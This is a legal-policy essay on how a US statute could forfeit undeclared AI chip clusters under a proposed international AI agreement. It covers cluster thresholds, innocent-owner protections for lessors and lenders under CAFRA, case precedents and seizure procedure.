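| Undeclared baggage | Someone left it out of a declaration and did not mention it before the examination | No | The government takes all 64, and the start-up owes a further $2 million |
| Unregistered firearms | It was "involved in any violation", including possession by a person to whom it is not registered | No | The government takes all 64 and may not sell them at public sale |
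| Biological agents | It relates to a weapons offense, or its type or quantity has no apparent peaceful justification | No | The start-up probably keeps them by proving an ordinary business use |
| Chemical weapons | A convicted person owned, possessed or used it, or it was proceeds or a means of the crime | Yes | Nothing until a conviction; after that, the start-up's assets, while the leasing company can claim its chips |

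The baggage model has an advantage for leased hardware because the separate penalty falls on whoever failed to declare the chips, here the start-up. In 1972 the Supreme Court regarded the forfeiture and penalty together as a reasonable estimate of the government's losses. A court today might examine more closely whether a total of $4 million is an excessive fine for hiding $2 million of chips. The leasing company would bear half of that loss even though it hid nothing.

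The firearms model is simple, but its wording would cause trouble for chips. Section 5861 makes it unlawful for a person to possess a firearm "which is not registered to him". A leasing company, its customer and the data center's operator can all, in some sense, possess the same chip. If the leasing company registered the 64 chips in its own name, the start-up would still be breaking a rule worded that way, even though inspectors would know exactly where the chips were. Under a chip clause, forfeiture should depend only on whether anybody has declared the chip. A leasing company that distrusts a customer could then protect its hardware by declaring it.

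Section 5861 also separately bans possessing a firearm with an altered serial number and possessing one with no serial number. The altered labels in the New Jersey warehouse suggest that both bans are well worth copying. If the start-up declared 40 of its 64 chips without listing serial numbers, it could say that whichever 40 the agents looked at first were the declared ones.

Section 5872 bans public sales of forfeited firearms, but the government may destroy them, sell them to states or transfer them to federal agencies. A chip law does not need to be that strict. An open auction would put chips back into circulation, but selling them to a company with a monitored facility would be safe and would recover some of their value.

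The biological clause is the closest of the four in purpose. Congress passed it in 1990 to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, and according to a note in the U.S. Code, the act is not meant to restrain peaceful research. At the forfeiture hearing, the government must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not). The owner can then win by proving that the material has a peaceful purpose and is of a type and quantity reasonable for that purpose.

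For chips, that defense would defeat the law. Nearly every owner of a hidden cluster could point to some peaceful use, and a start-up that rents out a customer-service chatbot can easily explain why it needs 64 chips. The duty to surrender chips applies regardless of their use, because its purpose is to put them where inspectors can see what they are doing. By the time of a trial, it may be impossible to reconstruct what an unmonitored cluster had been training. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would instead have governments assume that unauthorized AI development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. An American court would probably resist a presumption that strong, and a clause based on the missing declaration would not need it.

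The chemical weapons clause, from the 1998 act, would be the worst fit of the four. The government would get title only after convicting someone. Read literally, the clause would then reach anything that someone who took part in the crime had owned, held or used, including a founder's house. Third parties can claim their own property back under procedures borrowed from drug law, so the leasing company might well recover its chips. It might also have to pay for their handling and storage, because the owner or possessor of seized property is liable for those costs.

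That act also shows how easily a forfeiture clause can go wrong. Section 404 of the 1998 act punishes officials who leak confidential business information. It forfeits their property in the manner provided by section 229C, but that section is about pepper spray and other self-defense devices. The drafters presumably meant section 229B.

Owners would lose CAFRA's protections if Congress put the chip clause in Title 19 or Title 26, whatever its wording, because the customs carve-out covers both titles.

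### Turning the cluster threshold into a rule about property

The draft agreement's definition of a covered chip cluster is meant for governments. Congress would create four problems by copying it into a forfeiture statute.

The first concerns an owner with exactly 16 H100s, or two standard eight-chip servers. Article II covers clusters *greater* than 16 H100-equivalents, and Article V allows unmonitored chips to stay where they are if they total *less* than 16. Neither rule covers a holding of exactly 16, which many small owners will have.

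Counting chips is also unreliable because the definition has a separate memory limit. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them exceed the 1,280 gigabytes allowed, even though they have only the computing capacity of ten H100s. An owner could easily miss this in good faith.

The draft counts three eight-chip servers in one building together, but in a commercial data center they could belong to three unrelated customers. A state can simply declare the whole building. Under a forfeiture clause with the same wording, however, a customer could lose eight chips because of other customers' chips nearby, so the clause has to count chips by who controls them.

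Finally, the threshold can change. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. In an urgent case, the head of the coalition's technical body could change it immediately for thirty days before the governments on its Executive Council had to approve. The owner of two eight-chip servers could therefore be in breach of the law overnight. American owners should not face forfeiture under a new limit until the Commerce Department has published it and given them time to declare their chips.

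The following wording is meant to address these problems. It leaves out the definition of an AI chip, the amount of any penalty and the protection of innocent owners.

> (a) *Forfeiture.* The United States may bring a civil action to forfeit an AI chip in a covered cluster if nobody declared the chip by the deadline, or if the person controlling it disobeyed a written order to move it to a named monitored facility with room for it.
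>
> (b) *Covered cluster.* AI chips form a covered cluster if together they have more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, or than a lower limit that the Commerce Department published at least 60 days earlier. Chips count together if one person, or several people acting together, control them and the chips are in one building, have network links totaling more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a common task. Chips that counted together at any time after the United States signed the agreement still count together until the Department releases them.
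>
> (c) *Late declaration.* A late declaration protects a chip if the Department receives it before agents begin an inspection or give notice of one.
>
> (d) *Identification.* A declaration covers only the chips it lists by serial number or another approved identifier. A chip with an altered or missing number counts as undeclared unless a claimant proves that it is on the list.
>
> (e) *Attached equipment.* Forfeiture includes the boards and servers that hold the chips, and network equipment used mainly to connect them. It does not include buildings, power or cooling equipment, or stored data.
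>
> (f) *Honest mistake.* If a claimant proves that nobody hid the chips and that the failure to declare was a reasonable mistake, the court shall order the chips moved to a monitored facility instead of forfeiting them.
>
> (g) *Status.* The lack of a declaration does not make a chip contraband or property that is illegal to possess. While a chip belongs to a covered cluster, the government may return it only to a monitored facility.

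### Agents find 20 chips

Suppose agents find 20 undeclared H100s in a company's server room, where it could lawfully have kept 16. Forfeiting only the four extra chips would be proportionate, and a court would be unlikely to find it excessive. But it would make hiding chips cheap, because the company would lose only about $125,000 of hardware and keep the other 16 chips in an unmonitored room. Somebody would also have to decide which four to take, and if the company chose, it would hand over the four worst.

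Under the model wording, all 20 chips are forfeitable because each belongs to the undeclared cluster, so the company loses about $625,000. The drawback of this approach is that the owner of 16 chips loses nothing, while the owner of 17 can lose more than $530,000. An owner just over the threshold would have the best chance of arguing that the forfeiture is an excessive fine.

Subsection (f) covers cases in which the cliff would be plainly unfair. A university lab might have 16 working H100s and four dead ones in a cupboard. Broken chips count under the draft agreement, so the lab has 20. If it can show that it forgot about the ones in the cupboard, it has to move the chips but still owns them. A company that told its landlord the machines were for data storage could not use this defense. The claimant bears the burden of proof, so if nobody claims the chips, the government does not have to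 prove anyone's state of mind.

### Agents find a divided cluster

Now suppose that after the signing the start-up splits its 64 chips into groups of 16 in four buildings, disconnects the groups and gives them separate work.

Congress could count every chip that one person controls, wherever it is. This would be the easiest rule to apply, but it would also cover a hospital chain with one eight-chip server in each of three cities, which the draft agreement would not. Or the clause could follow Article V, which forbids dividing chips *to evade* the duty. That would exclude the hospitals, but the government would again have to prove a motive.

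The last sentence of subsection (b) relies instead on the chips' history. The 64 chips were together after the agreement was signed, so they still count as one cluster, and all of them are forfeitable if nobody declared them. The chemical weapons law is a partial precedent, since its definition of a weapon covers the components "together or separately". The rule starts from the signing because owners could otherwise split their clusters before Congress passed the law. It would not punish anyone for an earlier move that was legal at the time, since an owner could still avoid forfeiture by declaring the chips before the deadline.

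The difficulty is proving that there was a covered cluster. If agents find only one of the four cages, they will need serial numbers, delivery records or the first data center's access logs to connect its 16 chips to the other 48. Without that proof, they have to return the chips and cannot insist on a monitored facility under subsection (g).

The wording also misses a careful buyer who buys four lots of 16 chips from different sellers and keeps them apart. Those chips become a covered cluster only when the owner links them, houses them together or gives them a common task, which might take a weekend. For such cases, Scher and colleagues would rely on "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. A stricter law could require anyone who controls more than 16 H100-equivalents in total to declare them all, but require only actual clusters to be moved. The hospital chain would then have to file a form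 but could keep its servers where they are. This is probably the better rule if the government can protect the information, though it goes beyond the draft agreement.

### Servers, switches and everything else in the cage

In the original cage, the 64 chips might sit in eight servers, connected by two network switches that belong to the start-up. The data center's own router links the cage, and dozens of other customers, to the internet.

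The draft agreement does not settle how much of the surrounding hardware should be forfeited with the chips. It defines "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling, but Article V requires only the chips to be moved. Forfeiting the chips alone would match that duty, but it would be wasteful, because agents would have to dismantle working servers and the parts would be worth less than the whole. Whether to take the network switches is less clear. They are legal to own in any number, but fast connections help turn separate chips into a cluster, and an owner who kept the switches could rebuild sooner.

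Older laws give some idea of how far forfeiture should extend. *Forfeitures*, a regulation of the federal firearms bureau (ATF), provides for seizing, under a separate law, a vehicle, vessel or aircraft used to carry or conceal an illegal firearm, but does not mention buildings. The biological weapons law defines a "delivery system" partly as equipment *specifically designed* to spread an agent. That test would not work for a network switch, which is a general-purpose product, so the test in subsection (e) is how the owner mainly used it. The owner therefore forfeits the eight servers and two switches, while the data center keeps its router, cage and cooling system.

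The servers will also contain data, some of it belonging to the start-up's customers, who may need it the same day. Subsection (e) does not change who owns the data, so agents would need a procedure for copying it before they wiped or sold the machines. They might also find a model that the start-up had trained in violation of the agreement. Giving the start-up a copy of that model would defeat much of the purpose of the seizure, so the law would need a separate rule for illegally trained models.

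## Protecting lenders, lessors and other owners who did not know

The draft clause would let the government forfeit all 64 chips in the start-up's cage, although they belong to a leasing company and secure a lender's $1.2 million loan. Whether either company loses anything depends on the innocent-owner defense in the *Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000*. Congress' stated aim in the Act was "a more just and uniform procedure", but the defense is unavailable if the forfeiture clause is in certain parts of federal law, or if the chips are illegal to possess.

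### Who has a stake in an AI chip

The innocent-owner defense in section 983(d) of title 18 of the U.S. Code protects an innocent owner's interest in the property, so a court has to look at each person's stake separately. A leasing company that helped hide chips could lose its share while its innocent lender kept a claim on the same hardware.

Section 983(d) defines an owner as anyone with an ownership interest in the specific property the government seeks to forfeit. Such interests include leases, liens, mortgages and recorded security interests, which are lenders' publicly filed claims on collateral. The definition excludes general unsecured creditors, and nominees who have title on paper but no control. Someone who holds property for another person counts as an owner only if they identify that person and show a plausible legitimate interest in the property.

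The leasing company qualifies as an owner of the chips in the cage, and so does its lender if the lender has filed its security interest. The start-up's lease makes it an owner too, but not an innocent one. The data center's operator is at most looking after the chips for someone else. The start-up's shareholders and unpaid suppliers have no claim on any particular chip. A cloud customer who has paid the start-up in advance for a year of computing time probably has no such claim either, because it bought a service. A cloud tenant that rents named servers for its sole use has a better argument that it holds a lease.

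Ownership of AI chips is often split in this way. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, announced a $2.3 billion loan facility in August 2023 with its Nvidia chips as collateral, and another facility of $7.5 billion in May 2024. In January 2026, the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund that was spending $5.4 billion on data-center hardware to lease to Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Under that deal, xAI runs the chips, the Valor fund owns them, and the financiers depend on xAI's lease payments.

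Most of this money is in large, well-known data centers, whose chips would be hard to hide and easy to declare. The figures give an idea of how much lenders have at stake, but the risk of forfeiture would fall mainly on smaller leases like the start-up's, for which there seems to be no public total.

### What the owner has to prove

The claimant has to prove innocence by a preponderance of the evidence. The test depends on when the claimant acquired its interest.

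Someone who already had an interest in the property when the violation took place can protect that interest by proving either that they did not know about the violation or that, on learning of it, they did everything that could reasonably be expected to stop it. The statute's examples of reasonable steps include promptly telling the authorities and revoking the wrongdoer's permission to use the property. The statute does not require steps that would put someone in physical danger.

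Someone who acquired their interest later faces a stricter test. They must have bought in good faith and for value, without knowing or having reasonable cause to believe that the property was forfeitable. Carelessness can therefore defeat a later buyer's claim but not, on the statute's wording, an earlier owner's. A leasing company that never questions its customers is in a better position than a second-hand buyer who should have been suspicious, although a court would probably treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge.

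These tests suit the misuse of property better than a failure to file a form. Under the draft clause, chips become forfeitable if nobody declared them, and the leasing company knows that it did not declare them. It would have to argue that it thought the start-up had. This would be plausible for a company that leases eight chips to each of a hundred customers and cannot tell which of them have a covered cluster, but less so for a company that delivered 64 chips to one cage.

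The start-up misses the deadline on day 120, but its violation arguably continues every day after that. If the lender refinances the loan on day 200, it is therefore unclear whether it acquired its interest during the violation or after it. The stricter test should apply, because by then the lender can ask for proof of a declaration, but Congress would need to say so.

Second-hand buyers may need the defense most. Under the draft clause, chips from a hidden cluster stay forfeitable even after the owner splits them up, until the Commerce Department releases them. Someone who bought eight chips from a 64-chip cluster, for about $250,000 at 2025 prices, could lose them despite owning far fewer chips than the limit. CAFRA would protect this buyer if neither the price nor the paperwork gave cause for suspicion.

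### A good-faith buyer loses a Pissarro

In 1981 a thief took *Le Marché*, a print by Camille Pissarro, from a museum in the French Alps. Four years later, a gallery in San Antonio sold it for $8,500 to a company that Sharyl Davis partly controlled. After the company dissolved, Davis kept the print on display at home for more than ten years, then sent it to Sotheby's to sell. The French police learned of the auction and alerted the American authorities.

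According to *United States v. Davis* (2011), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, the government sued to forfeit the print on three grounds. Two relied on 18 U.S.C. 981, and Davis defeated both by proving that she was an innocent owner. The third relied on 19 U.S.C. 1595a, which covers stolen goods brought into the country. CAFRA's defense applies only to a "civil forfeiture statute", and the customs carve-out in section 983(i) excludes all of title 19 from that term. Davis therefore lost the print on the third ground and received no compensation. She also had to pay her own lawyers, because winning on the other two grounds had not saved any of the property.

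Congress does not seem to have decided that customs cases call for harsher rules. The court quotes David Smith, who wrote an insider's account of the reform, as saying that CAFRA's supporters left out title 19 so the bill would not stall in the House Ways and Means Committee, which handles customs bills. Davis argued that such an accident should not decide the case. Judge Gerard Lynch replied that courts must apply the law Congress passed, even if some members would have preferred a broader one. The Second Circuit later applied the same rule to a company that claimed an artwork and a Roman statue.

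The carve-out also covers the Internal Revenue Code, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 22 U.S.C. 401 and three statutes on sanctions and emergency powers. ECRA is not on the list. Unless Congress adds something to the contrary, innocent owners of AI chips would have the defense in some places and not in others:

| Where the chip clause goes | Does CAFRA's defense apply? |
|---|---|
| Title 50, next to ECRA | Yes |
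| Title 18, next to the biological and chemical weapons clauses | Yes |
| Title 22, as a new law to carry out the agreement | Yes |
| Title 22, as an amendment to section 401 | No |
| Title 19, with the customs laws | No |
| The Internal Revenue Code, following the firearms model | No |
| An order under the emergency-powers statutes, if a court allowed one | No |

The carve-out applies to anything "codified in title 19", but Congress might not choose the title itself. When it passes a free-standing act, the editors of the U.S. Code often decide which title to print it in. A drafter can avoid the problem by adding a sentence saying that section 983 applies wherever the clause is codified.

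The same sentence should deal with overlapping statutes. Davis lost because the government could seek forfeiture for the same theft under either title 18 or title 19. If someone had smuggled the 64 chips into the country before the leasing company bought them, the government could sue under section 1595a(c), and the company's innocence would be irrelevant.

### A secured creditor loses its crab

Even where CAFRA applies, section 983(d)(4) denies the innocent-owner defense for property that is illegal to possess. In the king crab case, Deep Sea Fisheries and a related company based their claim on a security interest in the Russian fishing boats' catch, and said they had not known of any violation of Russian law. Silverman held that if the government could prove at trial that the crab was illegal, nobody could be its innocent owner, regardless of what they had known.

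The Lacey Act provision in that case prohibits importing, selling, receiving, acquiring or buying illegally caught crab. It does not prohibit possessing it, but Silverman thought the other prohibitions were enough. So even if a chip law never prohibits possession, a penalty elsewhere in the act for receiving or buying an undeclared chip could take the defense away from every lender and lessor. The draft clause says that the lack of a declaration does not make a chip illegal to possess, and the rest of the act would have to be consistent with that.

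When the crab companies asked the Supreme Court to take the case, they pointed out that the trial court had arranged for someone to buy the crab, which seemed odd if it was illegal to possess. The Justice Department answered in its November 2005 brief, *Deep Sea Fisheries, Inc. v. United States*, that the court had been concerned about a valuable perishable commodity, and that its action had "cured" the crab's status as contraband. Undeclared chips would be easier to cure, since they only need to be declared and placed in a monitored facility. This makes it hard to justify denying the defense. The usual reason for denying it is that the government should not hand back something illegal, but an innocent leasing company could lawfully take its chips back in a monitored facility.

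A claimant can still recover lawful property that was seized along with contraband. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Ferro* (2012) concerned 1,679 seized firearms. Maria Ferro, whose husband had transferred his firearms to her, gave up the machine guns, silencers and other weapons that private citizens may not possess, and contested only the rest. Congress could likewise treat chips with altered serial numbers as contraband without affecting a lender's claim to the other chips in the cage.

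### Why the Constitution does not supply the defense

Police in Detroit caught John Bennis with a prostitute in an 11-year-old Pontiac that he and his wife, Tina, had recently bought for $600. A Michigan court declared the car a public nuisance and ordered its sale. Tina Bennis had not known what her husband was doing, but she got nothing for her share.

In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against Tina Bennis, who had challenged the forfeiture of a car she owned jointly with her husband. Chief Justice Rehnquist relied on "a long and unbroken line of cases" in which owners had lost property because of what others did with it, whether or not the owners knew. The Court therefore held that taking the car did not violate due process. It also held that the state did not owe her compensation under the Takings Clause, because it had acquired the car through a lawful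 forfeiture.

Several of those earlier cases involved lessors and lenders. In 1878, the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a distillery because the owner's tenant had cheated on liquor taxes. *Innocence Lost* (Boudreaux and Pritchard, 1996) describes a 1921 case in which a dealer that had kept title to a car as security lost it because the buyer had carried illegal alcohol. In 1974, the Court ruled against a company that had leased out a yacht, which Puerto Rican authorities seized over marijuana. The leasing company that owns the 64 chips would be in much the same position.

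In the 1974 yacht decision, the Court suggested that it might protect an owner who had done all that could reasonably be expected to prevent the illegal use (quoted in Beatty 1997). The Justice Department took Michigan's side in *Bennis v. Michigan*, but still argued in its brief that the Constitution protects such an owner against punitive forfeiture, and that Tina Bennis had not shown that she was one. The majority in *Bennis* did not treat the 1974 remark as binding.

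Justice Stevens, in a dissent that Justices Souter and Breyer joined, thought it fundamentally unfair to punish someone who had done nothing wrong. He accepted that the government could seize a freighter full of smuggled goods, but not an ocean liner on which one passenger had broken the law. The Federalist Society's *Forfeiting Reason* criticizes the majority's reply, which was roughly that the Court could consider the ocean liner case when one arose. Stevens's distinction would not help a chip lessor much, because every chip in a hidden cluster is part of the violation, like the freighter's cargo.

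Justice Kennedy's separate dissent would help more. He accepted strict forfeiture for ships, because a ship may be the only thing a court can reach when its owner is overseas. He saw no such need with cars, and would have protected an owner who was neither negligent nor complicit. His reasoning would allow strict forfeiture of chips owned by a foreign shell company, but would protect a blameless leasing company with an office in Ohio.

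Some of the justices in the majority had reservations too. Justice Ginsburg emphasized that the car was worth little and that Michigan's judges had discretion to prevent unfair results. Neither would necessarily be true in a case over $2 million of chips. Justice Thomas wrote that the Constitution "does not prohibit everything that is intensely undesirable". According to Taylor's *A Car Is Not a Pirate Ship*, he was concerned that governments might use forfeiture to raise revenue from innocent owners. Boudreaux and Pritchard argue that the Court got the history wrong, because the early forfeiture tradition was much narrower than Rehnquist described. A lessor could raise these points in a future case, but Congress should assume that innocent owners will have only the protection it writes into the statute.

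### The 64 chips under three versions of the law

If the government wins its case against the start-up's chips, which are still worth $2 million, the result for the two companies behind the start-up depends on where Congress put the clause and what it called the chips.

| Version | Neither company knew | The leasing company knew, but the lender did not |
|---|---|---|
| CAFRA's defense applies | The government gets only the start-up's lease | The government gets the leasing company's $800,000 share, and the lender keeps its $1.2 million claim |
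| The customs carve-out applies | The government gets all 64 chips and owes nobody | The same |
| The chips are illegal to possess | The government gets all 64 chips and owes nobody | The same |

The first version is lenient toward everyone, including the start-up. If neither company knew, the court could let the leasing company keep the chips and give the government a lien for the value of the lease. The draft clause would still require the chips to go to a monitored facility, so the government would meet its obligation under the agreement. But the start-up would lose no more than it would through criminal forfeiture, and punishing it would require a fine or a prosecution.

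If the leasing company knew and did nothing, the court has three options under section 983(d)(5). It can divide the property, let the lender keep the chips subject to a government lien, or give the chips to the government and have it compensate the lender. The 64 chips can be divided, but eight-chip servers are worth more whole, so the lender would probably get five of the eight servers, worth $1.25 million, and owe the government a small amount. If the government takes everything, it pays the lender only after the final forfeiture order and the sale. Chips lose value quickly, and if the 64 sold for $1 million, the lender would probably be at least $200,000 short.

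Under the carve-out, the leasing company loses the chips but still has to repay the loan. If the company has other assets, it bears the whole loss. If someone set it up only to own these chips, it will probably go bankrupt, and the lender will lose most of its money too. The lender would lose its collateral even if it had called the Commerce Department as soon as it became suspicious.

The third version leads to the same losses, but CAFRA's other rules still apply, so the government has to prove its case. In *Davis*, the government only had to show probable cause, and Davis then had to prove that the print was not forfeitable.

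### Would lenders police their borrowers?

The case for making innocent owners bear the loss is that they can often prevent the violation more easily than the government can. In the yacht case, the Supreme Court thought the threat of confiscation might make owners more careful about whom they trusted with their property. A chip lender can ask for serial numbers, visit the data center and withhold the next loan installment until it sees a declaration. If lenders stood to lose their collateral, many would take these steps, which would supplement the government's own inspections.

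Strict loss would also make it useless to invent a lessor, as the New Jersey suspects allegedly considered doing. CAFRA excludes nominees and requires claimants to prove their innocence, but the maximum civil fine for a frivolous claim is $5,000. Someone trying to recover $2 million of chips might well risk that, although a false claim under oath could also lead to a perjury charge.

It is less clear that the risk of losing property regardless of fault makes owners police anyone. As a lawyer described it to the Supreme Court, the yacht company's lease required the customer to keep paying rent even if the government forfeited the yacht, and to insure the company's interest. On paper, this shifted the loss to the customer. Chip lessors could copy those terms, but a promise from a start-up with no other assets is worth little. Lessors might stop leasing to start-ups and deal only with large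 companies, which are the least likely to hide a cluster.

Honest borrowers would pay for the rest, because a lender usually cannot tell which customers will hide chips and has to charge all of them for the risk. A lender that expected a 1 percent chance each year of losing its collateral and recovering nothing would need to charge about $12,000 more a year on a $1.2 million loan. The American Bankers Association was concerned enough about the general problem to file a brief supporting Tina Bennis, according to the Supreme Court's summary of the case. In the crab case, the importers warned that the ruling would raise seafood prices. The government's lawyers called this unfounded but offered no figures.

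Strict loss can also discourage reporting. A lender that discovers a hidden cluster after the deadline would lose its collateral by reporting it, so it might say nothing until the borrower had repaid the loan. The draft clause reduces this problem by protecting chips that are declared late but before an inspection. But a lender that doesn't know where the borrower has put the chips may be unable to declare them.

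On balance, innocent owners should have a defense, but CAFRA's version requires too little of those who acquired their interest before the violation. Ignorance is a reasonable excuse for a bank that finances a car, because the bank cannot monitor how the car is used. But under a surrender law, a lender could check the serial numbers of 64 chips against a government register in a few minutes.

### Remission and payment to lienholders

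Congress could instead keep a strict rule and soften its effects afterward. The traditional way is remission, the discretionary return of forfeited property. *The Founders' Forfeiture* disputes the history behind *Bennis* partly by arguing that early Treasury secretaries often returned property to owners who had not meant to break the law. If so, the strict rules Rehnquist cited were less harsh in practice than they look in the law reports.

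Remission would help some chip lessors, but it is a poor basis for a loan. The agency can refuse it, courts seldom review the refusal, and the chips may be obsolete by the time the agency decides. To value its collateral, a bank would have to guess how generous officials would be several years later.

Claimants can also negotiate. In 2011, while the government's forfeiture case was open, 112 tons of seized Russian king crab sold for about $2.5 million. The Justice Department (2012) later announced a settlement in which the government kept about $2.1 million and the importer, Harbor Seafood, got $300,000 and agreed to review its compliance and train its staff. An importer with a weak case might accept 12 percent of the sale price, but that would not cover much of a secured loan.

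A more predictable compromise is to pay lenders out of the sale proceeds. Michigan's nuisance statute, which Boudreaux and Pritchard quote, did this. The officer who sold the property had to deduct the costs, pay all liens in order of priority and send the balance to the state. If a bank had held a lien on the Bennises' Pontiac, it would have ranked ahead of the state, even though Tina Bennis got nothing.

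For chips, this rule would keep credit cheap and still let the government take the hardware. But it protects lenders and not lessors, who may be equally innocent. An owner planning to hide chips could also abuse the rule by first borrowing against them from a friendly company, which would then collect the proceeds of any forfeiture. The payment should therefore go only to lenders who are independent of the borrower and actually lent the money.

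The following subsections would complete the draft clause by combining CAFRA's defense with a duty to check and a right to payment:

> (h) *Innocent owners.* Section 983 of title 18 applies to any forfeiture based on a failure to declare or move an AI chip, whichever statute the government uses. A person who had an interest in the chip at the declaration deadline can rely on not knowing of the failure only if that person made reasonable checks that the chip had been declared or did not need to be. A confirmation from the Commerce Department's register in the past year is enough unless the person had reason to doubt it. A person who acquired an interest after the deadline must meet the test for later buyers.
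>
> (i) *Payment of liens.* If the government sells forfeited chips, it shall deduct the costs of storage and sale and then pay innocent lienholders in order of priority, up to the amount they are owed. A lienholder that the borrower controls, or that advanced no money, receives nothing.

Lenders need a way to check the register that doesn't reveal where everyone's chips are. They could enter a serial number and see only whether someone has declared that chip.

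In the example, the leasing company would enter its 64 serial numbers soon after day 120 and learn that nobody had declared any of them. If it knew which data center they were in, it could declare them immediately, and they would no longer be forfeitable unless agents had already begun or announced an inspection. If it did not know, it could tell the Commerce Department and cancel the lease, as an owner who learns of a violation is already expected to do under CAFRA. If it never checked, it would lose its $800,000 share, and a lender that had checked would still have first claim on the proceeds.

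## Taking a case from seizure to final disposal

The government would have to sue to forfeit the start-up's 64 chips, which are worth $2 million. Congress has generally limited administrative forfeiture, in which a federal agency can act without a judge, to property worth $500,000 or less. If every party waited until its deadline, they would still be filing their opening papers eight months after the seizure.

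### The $500,000 ceiling

The limit comes from section 1607 in the U.S. Code's *Customs Duties* title. It also applies to forfeitures under 18 U.S.C. 981 and 22 U.S.C. 401, because both statutes use customs procedure. If seized goods are worth more than the limit, the officer must report the case to the United States attorney, the district's chief federal prosecutor, who then sues. Congress last raised the limit in 1990, from $100,000.

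The $500,000 ceiling on forfeiture without a judge happens to be about what 16 H100s cost in 2025, and the surrender duty would begin just above 16 chips. At that price, every covered cluster of H100s is over the ceiling. But chips get cheaper as they age. If the price fell to $7,500 each, a 64-chip cluster would be worth $480,000, and an agency could forfeit it without a judge if nobody filed a claim, even though the cluster could still do as much illegal training as before. An agency might also try to value each eight-chip server separately, at $250,000 in 2025 prices. Section 1607 refers to the value of the seized merchandise, which more naturally means everything seized, but a chip law should make this explicit.

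The ceiling does not apply to merchandise "the importation of which is prohibited". An H100 is not a prohibited import today, but Congress might well ban imports of unregistered chips in the same law. Because the exception covers a kind of merchandise regardless of how a particular item entered the country, an agency could then argue that it may itself forfeit an undeclared cluster of any value. The drafters of the import ban probably would not intend that result.

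The *Fifth Amendment Integrity Restoration Act of 2026* (FAIR Act), a bill now in Congress, would end administrative forfeiture. Two House members from each party introduced it on February 20. It would require the government to notify owners within 7 days of a seizure and sue within 30. The government would also have to prove most cases by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than CAFRA's. The bill keeps the customs carve-out, so that standard would not apply to customs cases, but its ban on forfeiture without a court applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

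The bill is unlikely to pass soon. According to Modern Action's *FAIR Act of 2026*, the House version is in the Judiciary Committee with no vote scheduled. LegisTrack's *FAIR Act of 2025* shows that the Senate version, which Rand Paul introduced in January 2025, is also in committee. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. However, the idea has wide support. The House committee unanimously approved an earlier version in June 2023, according to the Institute for Justice's *House Judiciary Committee Moves Forfeiture Reform Forward*. The institute is a law firm that represents property owners. In a statement from Rep. Walberg's office, one of its attorneys objects that administrative forfeiture leaves the decision to "bureaucrats rather than judges".

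Most civil forfeitures never reach a judge. *Policing for Profit*, a 2015 study from the Institute for Justice, calculated that about 88 percent of the Justice Department's civil forfeitures between 1997 and 2013 were administrative. An agency can finish an administrative case only if nobody files a valid claim, so this is a rough measure of how many went uncontested. The figure is old and probably a poor guide to chip cases. Someone who loses a few thousand dollars in cash may decide that a lawyer would cost more, but a lender with $1.2 million at stake will file a claim. The uncontested chip cases are more likely to be those in which a shell company rented the cage and nobody dares to come forward.

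### A timetable for the 64 chips

Suppose agents empty the cage on March 1. CAFRA's best-known deadlines are 60 days for the government to send notice and 90 days for it to sue after receiving a claim. As section 983 is worded, both apply only when an agency has begun an administrative case, which it cannot do for $2 million of chips. The government could therefore hold the chips and sue at any time within the limitation period of several years. A surrender law should apply the deadlines to every chip seizure, and the CAFRA dates here are calculated as if it does.

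| Step | CAFRA | Older customs procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to owners | April 30, 60 days after the seizure | No fixed date; the agency publishes notice for at least three weeks |
| Claim to the agency | June 4, if the letter allows the minimum of 35 days; no bond | 20 days after first publication, with a bond of up to $5,000 |
| Government's lawsuit | September 2, 90 days after the claim | No fixed date within the limitation period |
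| Claim in court | October 7, if the notice allows the minimum of 35 days | The same |
| Answer to the complaint | October 28, 21 days after the claim | The same |
| Burden of proof | On the government | On the claimant, once the government shows probable cause |

The customs rules on published notice and bonds apply only below the ceiling.

### The raid and the inventory

Before March 1, the agents need to arrange storage for the chips. *Civil Seizure and Forfeiture*, part of the IRS's internal manual, covers planning for a seizure ahead of the warrant. Planning would matter more than usual here, because 64 H100s in an evidence room are a covered chip cluster even when switched off. Storing them in an ordinary warehouse instead of a declared facility would put the United States in breach of the agreement.

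Moving the chips is awkward for the same reason. The 14 days' notice that Scher and colleagues would require before a transfer would make it hard to keep a raid secret. But their draft exempts emergency transfers "undertaken for safety or security reasons", which a government reports as soon as practicable. American negotiators should get the other parties to agree in advance that seizing hidden chips counts as an emergency.

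Under 18 U.S.C. 981(b), agents generally need a warrant to seize the chips, which a judge issues in the same way as a search warrant. They can seize the chips without one if they have probable cause and find them during a lawful search or arrest. A judge in one district can issue a warrant for property in another, which would help if the start-up had spread its chips across four states. The U.S. Code gives the power to seize property this way to the Attorney General, the Treasury and the Postal Service, but not to the Commerce Department. A law that put Commerce in charge would have to give it that power.

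Before disconnecting anything in the cage, the agents should photograph each server and record every chip's serial number. They should also record the network links, which help show that the chips formed a cluster. Data-center chips usually also report an identifier to software, which is useful for checking a chip's identity if someone has changed the labels. The complaint then uses this inventory to describe the defendant property. For example, the full name of *United States v. One 1962 Aero Twin Commander 500B*, a 2023 case from the District Court of the Virgin Islands, includes the aircraft's tail and serial numbers. A chip complaint would need 64 serial numbers, probably in an attached list.

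### Notice, claims and the complaint

By April 30, the government has to send written notice to everyone who appears to have an interest in the chips. The start-up and the data center are easy to identify. Agents can find the leasing company from the lease or the manufacturer's sales records, and the lender from public filings. If the government learns of another owner later, it then has 60 days to send notice.

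The agency can extend the 60-day deadline for notice by up to 30 days, and a court can extend it further, if notice might lead someone to destroy evidence, flee or intimidate a witness. An extension would seldom help after a raid on a cage, since the customer will see that its servers are gone. It could help when agents intercept a delivery. The intended recipient of the New Jersey chips thought a thief had taken them, and an early notice letter would have ended the investigation.

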